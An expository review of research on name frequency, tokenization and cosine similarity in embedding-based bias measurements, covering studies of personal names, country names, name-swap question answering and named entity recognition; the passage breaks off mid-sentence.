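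Split names should also look more self-similar because each piece has the rest of the name next to it in all 1,000 sentences, so part of its context never changes. A single-token name has no such constant neighbour. Wolfe and Caliskan joined the embeddings of a two-token name end to end into one vector, but this does not raise the similarity by itself. If the pieces' embeddings have the same norm, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the pieces' cosines, so pieces with cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 between two sentences give a joined cosine of 0.8.

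This should matter most in GPT-2's output layer, where the model uses each embedding to predict the next token. If the tokenizer splits Latisha into "Lat" and "isha", the next token after "Lat" is "isha" in every sentence. After a single-token name, the model has to predict how the sentence continues, which differs each time. The gap between split and single-token names was larger there than in any other layer of the four models that Wolfe and Caliskan examined. Split names had an average self-similarity of 0.974, and single-token names 0.810. In BERT's semantic layer, the averages were 0.840 and 0.772.

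Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, provide more direct evidence that splitting matters. They compared embeddings of the same noun or verb in two sentences. In BERT, the similarities were higher for split words than for whole ones. In CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word from its letters and never splits it, the words that BERT splits were about as similar across sentences as the others. If rarity alone had caused the difference, it should have appeared in CharacterBERT as well. They averaged the pieces of a word instead of joining them, so the size of their effect may not carry over to the names. They also warn against comparing similarity scores between split and whole words.

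*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that a few numbers in an embedding can dominate the cosine. In most of GPT-2's layers, two tokens at the start of the input had an average cosine above 0.99, while tokens elsewhere averaged 0.62. A name's self-similarity in GPT-2 therefore depends partly on how many of the 1,000 sentences begin with Taylor. Every name begins the same number of sentences, but if a name is split into several tokens, only the first is at the start of the input.

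Separating frequency from token length takes names that differ in one but not the other, as in later experiments that vary token length separately.

### One template and two word lists

The first half of the paper's title, *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias*, refers to the association scores. To compute them, Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the sentence "This person's name is ___" and each attribute word into "This is ___". They scored each name much as WEAT does, then correlated the scores of non-White names with the names' frequency. A positive rho means rarer names were closer to the unpleasant words.

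| Word list | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| 8 words | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |

The abstract reports the correlation of 0.492. With the shorter list of words, BERT's correlation was about zero for the same names in the same template. T5 showed a positive correlation only with the shorter list. A real tendency to treat rare non-White names as unpleasant should not vanish when the researcher changes the words for "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

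Wolfe and Caliskan's p-value for the 0.492 correlation, 10⁻¹⁶⁷, is also puzzling. Their list has only 920 non-White names, and a correlation of 0.492 among 920 names has a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷. Either value is small enough to rule out chance, but the mismatch suggests that the calculation included other names or contained an error.

For gender, common names showed more bias. In BERT, the frequency of female names correlated negatively with their association with careers over families (rho = −0.553), so more common female names tended to be closer to family words. The correlation was −0.333 in XLNet and slightly positive in GPT-2 and T5.

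These scores also confound a name's frequency with the number of tokens it is split into. For the template test, Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the vectors of a split name's tokens instead of joining them, because cosine similarity requires two vectors with the same number of dimensions. As a result, a rare name's score usually came from an average of several vectors, while a common name's score came from one.

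### The transposed matrix

High self-similarity can have different causes. A model might hardly change a rare name's stored vector as it passes through the layers, so the name's embeddings are alike because they all stay near their starting point. Wolfe and Caliskan call this underfitting. Or the model might move the vector a long way but to almost the same place each time, as if the name were always in one of the few sentences where it appeared in training. They call this overfitting. To find out which was happening, they tried to measure how far each name's embeddings had moved from its initial embedding.

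They used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing two layers or two networks. The researcher runs the same examples through both and writes the results as two matrices, X and Y, with one row per example and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's average from that column, one computes

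CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when examples that are similar to each other in one matrix are also similar to each other in the other.

Wolfe and Caliskan used CKA to compare each name's initial embeddings (X) with its embeddings in a later layer (Y) across the 1,000 sentences. Frequent names had higher CKA scores in every layer examined except GPT-2's first, with a rho of up to 0.702 in BERT. Rare names seemed to move further from their initial embeddings but vary less between sentences, so Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted them.

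On 29 November, a year after publication, Wolfe (2022) reported in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* that the code had transposed the matrices before computing CKA, so the rows were neurons and the columns were sentences. After correcting this bug, he could no longer show a significant correlation between name frequency and CKA in the models studied. The one-paragraph erratum gives no corrected figures.

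Even without the bug, CKA was the wrong tool for this question. A name's stored vector is the same in all 1,000 sentences. If X contains only that vector, all its rows are identical, subtracting the column averages leaves only zeros, and the formula gives 0/0. BERT and GPT-2 also add a vector for a word's position in the sentence. If Wolfe and Caliskan included it, X varies only with the name's position. CKA then measures whether the name's later embeddings vary with its position, which has no bearing on overfitting. So the corrected result isn't evidence that rare names stay close to their stored vectors either.

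Oddly, the transposed version comes closer to what they wanted to know. If X contains the stored vector and the embeddings are about equally long, the faulty formula works out to roughly

average squared cosine between the stored vector and the later embeddings / typical cosine among the later embeddings.

The numerator measures closeness to the stored vector, but the denominator is nearly the same as self-similarity, which was higher for rare names. Two names with a numerator of 0.36 would be equally close to their stored vectors, but they would score 0.47 and 0.43 if they had BERT's average self-similarities for single-token and split names, 0.77 and 0.84. The original correlations may therefore partly reflect the difference in self-similarity.

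The error did not affect the name counts, the single-token shares, the association scores or the self-similarity correlations, none of which involve CKA. The finding that the embeddings of rare names varied less across identical sentences in all four models still holds. But without the CKA results, there is no evidence to favour overfitting over underfitting as the explanation, or either of them over an effect of token length. The abstract of Wolfe and Caliskan's paper in the official conference record still gives the 0.702 and says that the models overfit rare names.

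## Country names in twenty identical sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan could not separate the frequency of a name from its token length. In their 2022 study of country names, Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only names that BERT stores as a single token. They started from the complaint that journalists often write about Africa as if its countries were interchangeable, and asked whether BERT's embeddings also blur some countries together. They measured this first in ordinary sentences and then in twenty sentences they wrote themselves.

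Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 34 have names of more than one word, and BERT's tokenizer splits another 25, which leaves 134 single-token names. Excluding the rest matters because the way split names are handled can determine the result. Zhou and colleagues found that names outside BERT's vocabulary were more similar to one another than single-token names were when they averaged each name's pieces (0.668 against 0.628), but less similar when they used only the first piece (0.589 against 0.625).

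But the restriction also removes most of the rarest names. Single-token names occur 74,882 times on average in the reconstructed training text, compared with 8,711 for names of three tokens and 4,309 for longer ones. A narrower range of frequencies usually weakens a correlation, so the correlation with frequency might have been stronger if all 193 names could have been compared fairly. The United States and the United Kingdom are also missing, because their names have two words.

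### Distinctiveness in ordinary sentences

Zhou and colleagues call a country distinctive if its embedding is unlike those of other countries. For each name n they computed

average similarity of n = (1/133) · Σ cos(n, m), summed over the other 133 names m,

and averaged the result over ten trials. A low average similarity means high distinctiveness. France had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59.

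They then fitted a straight line to the 134 averages:

average similarity = a + b · log(frequency) + residual.

The slope b is the change in similarity per unit of log frequency, and the residual is the part of similarity that the line doesn't predict. The slope was −0.0061, so more frequent names tended to be less similar to the rest. Frequency explained 8.4% of the variance in similarity (a correlation of −0.29).

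A separate comparison of the rarest and most common names is harder to interpret. The 10% least frequent names had an average similarity of 0.610 to each other, and the 10% most frequent had 0.582. Zhou and colleagues conclude that countries with rare names are more likely to be conflated. But the average over all single-token names was about 0.63, so the rarest names were less similar to each other than the average pair. Unless the two calculations differed, names of middling frequency must have been the most similar, and a straight line doesn't describe that pattern well.

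The result also differs from earlier findings on older embeddings with one vector per word. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) describes evidence that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. If that held here, both groups should have been above the overall average.

### The same regression in identical sentences

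France might look distinctive in ordinary sentences because people write about it alongside more varied subjects. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with every name in the same twenty sentences. Frequency then explained 8.6% of the variance, and they describe the two results as consistent.

The explained variance hardly changed, but the slope shrank by more than half, from −0.0061 to −0.0027. The paper does not discuss this. The first three rows of the table come from the paper's regression output, and the rest were calculated from that output for this comparison.

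| | Ordinary sentences | Twenty identical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a | 0.6973 | 0.8458 |
| Slope b | −0.0061 | −0.0027 |
| Variance explained | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Change for a tenfold rise in frequency | −0.014 | −0.006 |
| Standard deviation of the residuals | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Predicted average similarity of India | 0.617 | 0.810 |
| Predicted average similarity of Barbados | 0.639 | 0.820 |

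The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, so the calculation assumes natural logarithms. At the average frequency of 74,882, the first line predicts a similarity of 0.63, which matches the reported average. With base 10 it would predict 0.67, and with base 2, 0.60. A tenfold rise in frequency adds 2.303 to the natural logarithm, so the similarity changes by 2.303 × −0.0061 = −0.014 in ordinary sentences and 2.303 × −0.0027 = −0.006 in identical ones.

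The standard deviation of the residuals follows from the log-likelihood L, a measure of fit that statistical software prints with a regression:

σ² = exp(−2L/n − 1) / 2π.

With n = 134, the reported log-likelihoods of 330.05 and 440.48 imply residual standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.009. The slope and the residual spread both shrank to about 44% of their original size. They had to shrink by nearly the same factor because the two regressions use the same 134 frequencies and explain almost the same share of the variance.

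Frequency therefore mattered as much as before relative to the other differences between countries, but less than half as much in absolute terms. India occurs about 37 times as often as Barbados, and the predicted gap between them fell from 0.022 to 0.010. This drop matters to someone who plans to treat every pair above a fixed cosine as a match, but not to someone who only wants to rank countries by distinctiveness.

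When the effect halved, the typical similarity also rose from about 0.63 to 0.82, which halved its distance from the maximum of 1. Sharing all the other words of a sentence probably pulls two names' embeddings together, and this would shrink every difference between countries, including the ones related to frequency. Ordinary sentences may therefore not have caused the missing half of the effect. To separate the two explanations, one could compare France in one of the twenty sentences with Haiti in another. Both names would still appear in the full set, but no pair would share a sentence.

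The slopes are also rather uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.010 to −0.003 and from −0.004 to −0.001, and overlap slightly. The intervals may be too narrow, because the regression treats the 134 averages as independent, although the cosine between France and Haiti, for example, is part of both countries' averages. A permutation test that shuffled the frequencies among the names would avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues used a permutation test for the rarest and most common names but not for the regressions.

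Zhou and colleagues had already tried identical sentences in their 2021 paper, using a different measure. They found the smallest sphere containing all of a name's embeddings and compared its radius across regions. The average radius for African names was 85% of the North American average in ordinary sentences and 87% in identical ones. For European names, it was 92% in ordinary sentences and 89% in identical ones. The regional gaps stayed about the same size. Each measurement uses the embeddings of only one name, so it never compares two names in the same sentence.

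### What the sentences take for granted

The twenty sentences include "I live in COUNTRY", "The geography of COUNTRY is fascinating" and "The government of COUNTRY is facing criticism". Four mention history, and another says the country fought in a number of wars. Three are about travel, and none is about football, food or music.

A few of the sentences contain errors, such as "I am interesting in traveling to COUNTRY". This kind of error is the same for every name, so it can't directly favour one, though it makes the sentence less like the text BERT learned from. Missing articles are worse because they affect only some names. The sample includes both Barbados and the Bahamas, and the lack of an article makes "I live in Bahamas" ungrammatical but doesn't affect "I live in Barbados".

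Other sentences suit some countries better than others. "COUNTRY is developing its economic sector rapidly" sounds more natural for Cambodia than for Germany. "I never thought to visit COUNTRY until my neighbor told me about it" implies that the country is an unusual destination, which is odd for France. Another describes an athlete winning an Olympic medal, which many countries have never won. The same sentence may therefore be ordinary for one name and surprising for another, and BERT's embeddings could reflect that. This would be a real difference in how BERT processes the names, but it would partly depend on what the writers assumed about a typical country.

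Zhou and colleagues report only one regression for all twenty sentences, so a reader can't tell whether the slope is similar in each sentence or comes mainly from a few. They could have shown this by reporting a slope for each sentence from the same data. More sentences would also help. A 2026 audit of country names used thousands of generated sentences.

Some country names also have other meanings. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues left out Chad, Georgia, Guinea, Jordan and Mali for this reason, but the 2022 sample includes Chad and Guinea. Guinea has a recorded frequency of 54,010, slightly higher than Syria's and well above Uganda's, and a simple word count would include mentions of Papua New Guinea and Equatorial Guinea. The test sentence "I live in Chad" makes clear that Chad is a country, but the frequency count still includes Wikipedia's mentions of men called Chad. Such counting errors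 usually flatten a regression slope, so they may hide part of a real relation.

### Frequency, wealth and neighbours

The abstract of the 2022 paper attributes the differences in representation to frequency ("due to frequency"). Using identical sentences rules out differences between the test sentences as an explanation, but it doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Zhou and colleagues observed frequency rather than changing it, and it correlates with many other things.

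Wealth is the most obvious example. The correlation between a country's frequency and its gross domestic product (GDP) was 0.82. The correlation of average similarity with GDP was −0.28, nearly the same as the −0.29 with frequency. From these three figures one can estimate how strongly similarity would be related to each factor if the other were held constant. This partial correlation is

(r₁ − r₂ · r₁₂) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)),

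where r₁ is the correlation with the factor of interest, r₂ the correlation with the other factor and r₁₂ the correlation between the two. The result is about −0.11 for frequency and −0.08 for GDP. With 134 countries, neither is distinguishable from zero. Together the two factors explain about 9% of the variance, hardly more than either alone. The estimate is rough, because the paper may have calculated the 0.82 on a larger set of countries, but it suggests that these data can't tell an effect of frequency from an effect of something else that comes with wealth.

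The link between wealth and mentions also appears outside BERT's training text. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found correlations of 0.84 and 0.81 between a country's GDP and the number of captions that mention it in two large image collections. The correlation with population was only 0.32. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found a positive association with GDP in all five collections of images and text it examined. A researcher who used another English collection would probably face the same confound.

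Texts about rich and poor countries also differ in content. In *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?* (2023), Libovický put the names of 40 European countries into templates that all meant "They come from COUNTRY" and looked for the direction in which the sentence embeddings varied most. In all four models, this direction mostly separated Eastern from Western Europe. Its average correlation with GDP ranged from 0.47 to 0.79. The test sentences were the same for every country, so the models must have learned the division during training. How often countries are mentioned probably doesn't explain it alone, since Eastern Europe has both large, often-mentioned countries and small ones.

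*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows more directly what names pick up from their training contexts. In embeddings with one vector per word, it found that the names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of places further west were closer to American universities such as Purdue. These associations reflect who writes about the places, not the places themselves, and a researcher can't remove them by choosing a neutral test sentence.

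More than 91% of the variance in distinctiveness remains unexplained in the identical sentences. Little of this can be random noise, because BERT gives the same embedding every time it processes the same sentence. The names must differ in other ways that affect their similarity.

One possible explanation is that the list includes more countries from some regions than from others. If every pair of countries in the same region had a cosine of 0.7 and every other pair 0.6, a country in a region with 40 of the 134 names would have an average similarity of 0.629, while one in a region with 10 names would have 0.607. This gap of 0.022 is as large as the predicted gap between India and Barbados in ordinary sentences, but it arises only because the first country shares its region with more of the names. Africa has 54 UN members, so this effect could make African countries look less distinctive than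 North American ones. Comparing countries only within their own region would remove it.

Later studies found similarly modest relations with frequency. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, put almost 40,000 place names into the same question, "Where is X in the world?", and trained a simple regression to predict each place's coordinates from its embedding. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, but the correlation was mild, and in the smallest model it was not significant. They counted country names rather than place names because many place names are ambiguous. For example, the Swiss town of Fully shares its name with a common English word.

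Larger models located places more accurately on every continent, but their errors were distributed less evenly between countries. Godey and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is relative to the average error. If every country's error falls by the same amount, the coefficient rises even though the absolute differences stay the same. As with the two regressions on country names, relative and absolute differences can change differently, so anyone claiming that larger models are more biased should specify which they mean.

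*Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) extended the question to generated text. Language models tended to write more distinctive stories about places in frequently mentioned countries, and the correlation was moderate to high for every model tested. The paper suggests that a lack of training data might explain the pattern, which is more cautious than saying the pattern is "due to frequency".

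### Is it the countries or the cosine?

A low cosine between two country names doesn't necessarily mean that BERT represents the countries as very different. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines with human judgments and found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words. In one test, people had judged whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. For the most frequent tenth of the words, they judged the meaning to be the same 54% of the time, but a cosine threshold tuned to match such judgments classified it as the same only 25% of the time.

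A second test used 1,406 pairs of different words that people had rated for similarity on a scale up to 10. For pairs with the same human rating, the cosine fell by 0.0079 for each one-unit increase in the two words' average log frequency (this time in base 2). Doubling the frequency of one word raises that average by half a unit, so the cosine should fall by about 0.0040.

On the same scale, doubling a country's frequency lowers its average similarity by 0.0042 in ordinary sentences and by 0.0019 in identical ones. The decline in ordinary sentences is almost exactly what one would expect of any words that people consider equally similar. The close match is partly luck, because the two samples differ and the word pairs were mostly not names, but it means that the first regression needs no special explanation involving countries. The identical sentences have no such benchmark, because nobody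 has collected human ratings for word pairs that share a sentence.

The likely mechanism is the spread of a word's embeddings. Across 39,621 words, the cosine paper found a correlation of 0.62 between a word's log frequency and the radius of the sphere around ten of its embeddings. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, provide a way to connect spread with cosine. For any word,

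Q = M + V,

where Q is the average squared length of its embeddings, M the squared length of their average and V their variance around that average. In BERT's middle layer, Q hardly changed with frequency, while V rose and M fell.

If two words x and y come from unrelated sentences, a typical cosine between them is then roughly

cos(average of x, average of y) · √(Mx/Qx) · √(My/Qy).

The more a word's embeddings vary, the smaller its factor √(M/Q), and the lower its cosines with everything else. This inference is not in the paper, but it follows from the definitions if the embeddings of each word have similar lengths. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira give M = 239.9 and Q = 494.1 for "once", and M = 404.5 and Q = 485.6 for "winked", so the factors are 0.70 and 0.91. Even if the average embeddings of both words were equally close in direction to that of some third word, the typical cosine would be about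 a quarter lower for "once".

This could also explain why the slope changed from −0.0061 to −0.0027 in the twenty sentences. When two names appear in the same sentence, its other words shift both embeddings in partly the same direction, so the variation that used to lower the cosine now partly raises it. Frequent names vary more, so their cosines would rise more, and the slope would become flatter. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it on country names.

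Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, proposed another explanation. They found that the average embeddings of frequent words were longer, and suspected that dividing by these lengths made the cosine too small. But a longer vector doesn't by itself lower a cosine. Doubling every number in a vector doubles both the numerator of the formula and the vector's length, so the cosine stays the same. Faruqui and colleagues also note that cosine compares vectors as if all had length 1.

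The evidence about length also conflicts. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the average embedding got shorter as word frequency increased, not longer. Tokenization may explain the conflict. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues sampled nearly a million words, far more than the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokenizer must have split most of them. In the country-name study, names split into more pieces had shorter vectors when the pieces were averaged (r = −0.92). Rare words might therefore have short vectors because they are split.

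Their correction can still be useful without the explanation. It multiplies each length in the cosine formula by

α = 1 + m · (b − log frequency),

with m = 0.00427 and b = 4.821 for ordinary words. Since the lengths themselves stay in the formula, the corrected value is just the old cosine divided by both words' α. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs 100,000 times has an α of 0.971, so the cosine between two such words rises by about 6%.

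In pairs of sentences that share a word, the correction made cosine similarity fall 52% less steeply with word frequency when the word's meanings were the same and 57% less steeply when they differed. Some of the decline remained, so "solving" is too strong a word. The corrected measure identified 84% of the pairs with the same meaning, up from 75%, but a larger share of the pairs it classified as having the same meaning actually differed.

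In the country regressions, the correction would change the slope from −0.0061 to about −0.0035 in ordinary sentences, and from −0.0027 to about +0.001 in identical sentences. The last value is not distinguishable from zero. This calculation is rough, because Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues fitted m and b to pairs of the same word in different sentences and used another version of BERT. They also say it is unclear how their correction affects tests of social bias. Still, if a 6% adjustment can remove the relation, it is weak evidence that BERT represents rich countries as more distinct.

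With a different measure, the relation can reverse, making rare words more distinctive. In a 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize a word from one of its embeddings after seeing a single example. The classifiers were wrong 3% of the time for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences and 40% of the time for words with more than 10 million. Both results can hold because a rare word's embeddings may form a small, tight cluster that lies close to other clusters without overlapping them, while a frequent word's embeddings spread out and mix with those of other words.

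In *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025), Zhou, Gao and colleagues used this kind of classifier to replace cosine. Their measure of the similarity of "burgundy" to "red" is the probability that a classifier labels an embedding of "burgundy" as "red". On three sets of word pairs, its correlations with human ratings were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44, somewhat better than cosine's 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39. Running it on the 134 countries in the twenty sentences would show whether France is still more distinctive than Haiti. Human ratings of country pairs would also help, because many English speakers may well find France more distinctive, in which case the cosines might accurately reflect a human bias.

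The cosines can still cause harm. A search engine that treats every pair above 0.7 as a match will confuse Haiti with more countries than it confuses France with, whatever the reason. But the remedy would be to change the measure or the threshold, whereas a fault in what BERT has learned about Haiti would call for different training.

### Extra training for twenty countries

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether BERT could fill in a country's name when it was hidden in Wikipedia sentences, using 100 sentences for each of the 134 countries. BERT was right 42% of the time for the richest quarter of countries and 26% for the poorest. Each country again had its own sentences, so context was again a confound, since sentences about China may contain better clues than sentences about Chad.

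They then picked twenty countries at random, from India to Barbados, and trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each, in four passes. This is the only experiment in the paper that changed the training rather than just observing its results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the twenty countries | 31.75% | 44.55% |
| Accuracy for the other countries | 31.56% | 28.89% |
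| Share of country guesses that named one of the twenty | 17.62% | 44.44% |

The twenty countries were the right answer in about 15% of the test sentences, but after the extra training they made up 44% of BERT's country guesses. Much of the improvement may therefore come from guessing these names more often rather than from better use of context. Accuracy for all 134 countries, weighted by the number of countries in each group, went from 31.6% to 31.2%, so the gains for the twenty were slightly outweighed by losses for the others.

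The experiment shows that more training sentences can make BERT produce a name more often. It does not show why some names are more distinctive, because Zhou and colleagues did not report the cosines again after the training. They also changed several things at once. The twenty countries appeared more often and in new combinations of contexts, and the added sentences came at the very end of training, so no later text diluted their effect.

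The added frequency was small in any case. Barbados already had 13,829 occurrences, so 4,000 more would raise its log frequency by only 0.25, even if each of the four passes counts separately. The regression for identical sentences would then predict a fall in average similarity of less than 0.001. A fairer test of frequency would train two models from scratch on the same text, but with the names France and Haiti swapped in one of them. If Haiti then became as distinctive as France had been, the cause would be the training sentences, not the name. Training a third model on fewer sentences containing France, but with the same range of subjects, could separate the effect of the number of sentences from that of their variety.

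## Fame, demographics and token length in first-name swaps

A difference between two embeddings may never affect what a model writes, so Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord put first names into identical prompts and examined the output in *You are grounded!* (2020). They found that a name such as Donald can evoke a famous person with that name even when the sentence is about someone else. Using identical prompts cannot remove this effect, which may have nothing to do with sex or race.

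### The famous bearer of a common name

Shwartz and colleagues gave language models sentence openings that ended in a first name and recorded the most probable next word. The table shows some results for the largest version of GPT-2.

| First name | "A new report from CNN says that ..." | "A newly published biography of ..." | "I want to introduce you to my best friend, ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump (99%) | Trump (93%) | Trump (34%) |
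| Marco | Rubio (98%) | Polo (68%) | no surname |
| Robert | Mueller (82%) | F. Kennedy (14%) | no surname |
| Elizabeth | Warren (90%) | Taylor (17%) | no surname |

The person a name brings to mind depends partly on the sentence around it. "Marco" suggests Marco Rubio in a news story and Marco Polo in a biography. A researcher who uses a template about current affairs may therefore unintentionally compare politicians instead of ordinary first names.

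The training text matters too. On average over four prompts, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, produced the famous surname for 45% of the first names of people in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for 5%. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, did so for 15% of the names from the news but 42% of those from history. These models also differ in size and design, so the training text may not explain the whole gap.

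Shwartz and colleagues then had the models continue "Donald is a" and the same phrase with other names, 50 times each, and scored the continuations for negative sentiment. With the largest GPT-2, Donald averaged 0.546, compared with 0.331 across all names. Fame does not explain every high score, since Alice had the highest, 0.620, and their lists of famous people include no Alice. When they changed the length of the continuations or the sampling method, Alice dropped out of the ten most negative names in two of three reruns, while Hillary remained in all three.

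### Swapping two people in a question

Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short reading-comprehension templates to test whether such associations can change an answer. Each template has slots for two names of the same gender. The appendix of *You are grounded!* gives six. In one, the first person likes to ski and the second likes to surf, and the question is who is more likely to live in Vermont. Another describes one person as technologically savvy and the other as a Luddite, then asks who is more likely to use a personal server for their email. In a third, one person argues for shorter prison sentences, and the question is which of the two is tougher on crime.

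The right answer depends on the role, not the name. If Hillary and Ruth trade places, the model should still pick whoever is now the skier. Shwartz and colleagues measured the share of swaps that caused a flip, meaning that the model switched to the other role.

If the model always answers with one of the two names, a flip means it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Accuracy is then the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share of flips. The last two columns of the table follow from this. SQuAD trains a model to find answers in a paragraph, and Winogrande trains it to choose which of two people or things fills a blank. RACE consists of questions from school reading exams. RoBERTa is a 2019 model that uses BERT's design but was trained on more text.

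| Model | Further training | Accuracy on templates | Flips | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, small | SQuAD | 49.6% | 15.7% | 42% | 43% |
| XLNet, small | SQuAD | 54.5% | 7.3% | 51% | 42% |
| RoBERTa, large | SQuAD | 82.2% | 9.8% | 77% | 13% |
| XLNet, large | SQuAD | 82.9% | 14.8% | 76% | 10% |
| RoBERTa, large | RACE, SQuAD | 87.9% | 7.7% | 84% | 8% |
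| RoBERTa, large | Winogrande | 90.5% | 2.5% | 89% | 8% |
| RoBERTa, large | RACE, Winogrande | 96.1% | 0.2% | 96% | 4% |

A model with a low flip rate can still make many errors. For example, a model that always chose the first person mentioned would never flip. The small XLNet flipped half as often as the large one, but it picked the wrong role in both orders for 42% of the pairs.

Most flips came from a few templates. For the large RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, the flip rate was 31.2% in the five most affected templates and would average 4.7% in the other 21 if all templates had the same number of pairs. The questions about Vermont and private email servers seem to be written with Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton in mind. Such templates can show that fame changes answers, but their average flip rate doesn't estimate how often it would do so in ordinary text.

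Famous names were prominent among those that flipped most. In the large RoBERTa, Hillary ranked first with 34.6% and Emily second with 19.6%. In the large XLNet, Emily ranked first and Jennifer fourth. Neither Emily nor Jennifer appears in the lists of famous people, so something other than fame must have affected the answers for these names.

Training on Winogrande nearly removed the effect. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that its many examples with interchangeable names taught the model to treat names generically. *Causal Intervention for Mitigating Name Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension* later reduced name bias on SQuAD by adjusting individual neurons and tokens, and accuracy on the original questions remained competitive.

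Shwartz and colleagues used common American names, which they describe as stereotypically White and Western, so they could not test whether a name's rarity or the likely race of its bearers also affects how a model treats the name.

### Capital letters and other meanings

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, tested named entity recognition systems, which find the people, places and organisations in a text. They put 123 first names into identical sentences and measured how often each system labelled the name as a person. The names came from eight groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender, with about 15 names in each.

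Their main templates had three slots for names, as in "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash." The 123 names can fill three slots without repeats in about 1.8 million ways (123 × 122 × 121), so some 120 templates gave 217 million sentences. They also replaced the name in 289 real news sentences.

A capital letter is a strong clue that a word is a name. A system might rely on it more for some names than for others, so Mishra and colleagues repeated the test in lower case. The table shows the best and worst recognised groups in the three-slot templates for four of their six systems. Three of the four differ in the embeddings they use, and the fourth, CoreNLP, is a ready-made language toolkit.

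| System | Best group, normal text | Worst group, normal text | Best group, lower case | Worst group, lower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Muslim male, 92.7% | Muslim female, 81.3% | Muslim male, 90.3% | Muslim female, 79.8% |
| GloVe | White male, 97.0% | Hispanic male, 79.4% | White female, 83.6% | Black female, 68.6% |
| ConceptNet | White male, 96.4% | Black female, 70.4% | Black male, 9.1% | Black female, 0.2% |
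| CoreNLP | White female, 97.2% | Black female, 79.4% | Hispanic female, 5.8% | Muslim male, 0.9% |

CoreNLP and the ConceptNet system recognised hardly any names without capitals, so there was little room for a gap. Mishra and colleagues note that the bias was no longer evident in such cases, but a system that misses nearly everyone isn't thereby fair. The ELMo and GloVe systems still worked, and their gaps shrank only from 11 to 10 and from 18 to 15 percentage points. Capital letters therefore don't explain most of the difference in these two systems. (The developers of the ConceptNet embeddings had already tried to remove gender and ethnic bias from them, with little apparent benefit here.)

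Another explanation is that some names have other meanings. The ELMo system recognised Jana, Santiago and Salma least well and often labelled them as places. It recognised "Syedtiastephen", an invented name, 93.2% of the time, more often than the average name in any of the eight groups. Evidently, this system could be worse at recognising a name it had seen in training than one it had never seen.

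How often a group's names occurred in the recognition training data doesn't explain the ranking either. The GloVe system recognised 79% of the Hispanic male names, which occurred 89 times in that data, and 97% of the White female names, which occurred only 17 times.

Mishra and colleagues left out BERT partly because its tokenizer splits names into different numbers of pieces, which would have added another factor to control. Three years later, An and Rudinger included that factor in their experiment.

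### Rates of falling for a wrong answer

An and Rudinger's 2023 experiment grouped 686 names into 24 cells by race or ethnicity (four groups), gender (two) and token length (three). Twenty-two cells hold 30 names each, but the two cells for three-token Asian names hold only 7 male and 19 female names. This grouping lets a researcher compare, for example, Black and White female names that BERT's tokenizer keeps whole.

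The questions come from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about everyday situations in which each question has one correct answer and two wrong ones. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes that it will come true. When asked to describe this person, the model should choose "a believing person" over "a cynical person", whether the name is Kai or Nancy. An and Rudinger reason that if the correct answer does not depend on the name, the name should not affect the model's choice.

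They note that the assumption fails elsewhere. Adam Smith was born in 1723 and Bessie Smith in 1894, so a model that ignored the first name would get a question about their births wrong. Pronouns can cause trouble even in Social IQa, because the method replaces only the name. At least one situation concerns someone's career in "her hobby", where a male name would clash with the pronoun, as in the sentences about Taylor. Such clashes could affect comparisons between genders but should matter less for comparisons between races within one gender.

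The method, from *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022), starts with a correct answer, hides up to three of its tokens and has RoBERTa fill the gaps. "A very aggressive and talkative person" might become "a pretty smart and sensitive person". This produces a huge number of wrong answers, or distractors, without anyone deciding in advance which stereotypes to look for. A BERT model trained on Social IQa then chooses between the correct answer and two distractors.

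For each word w and name n, the success rate is

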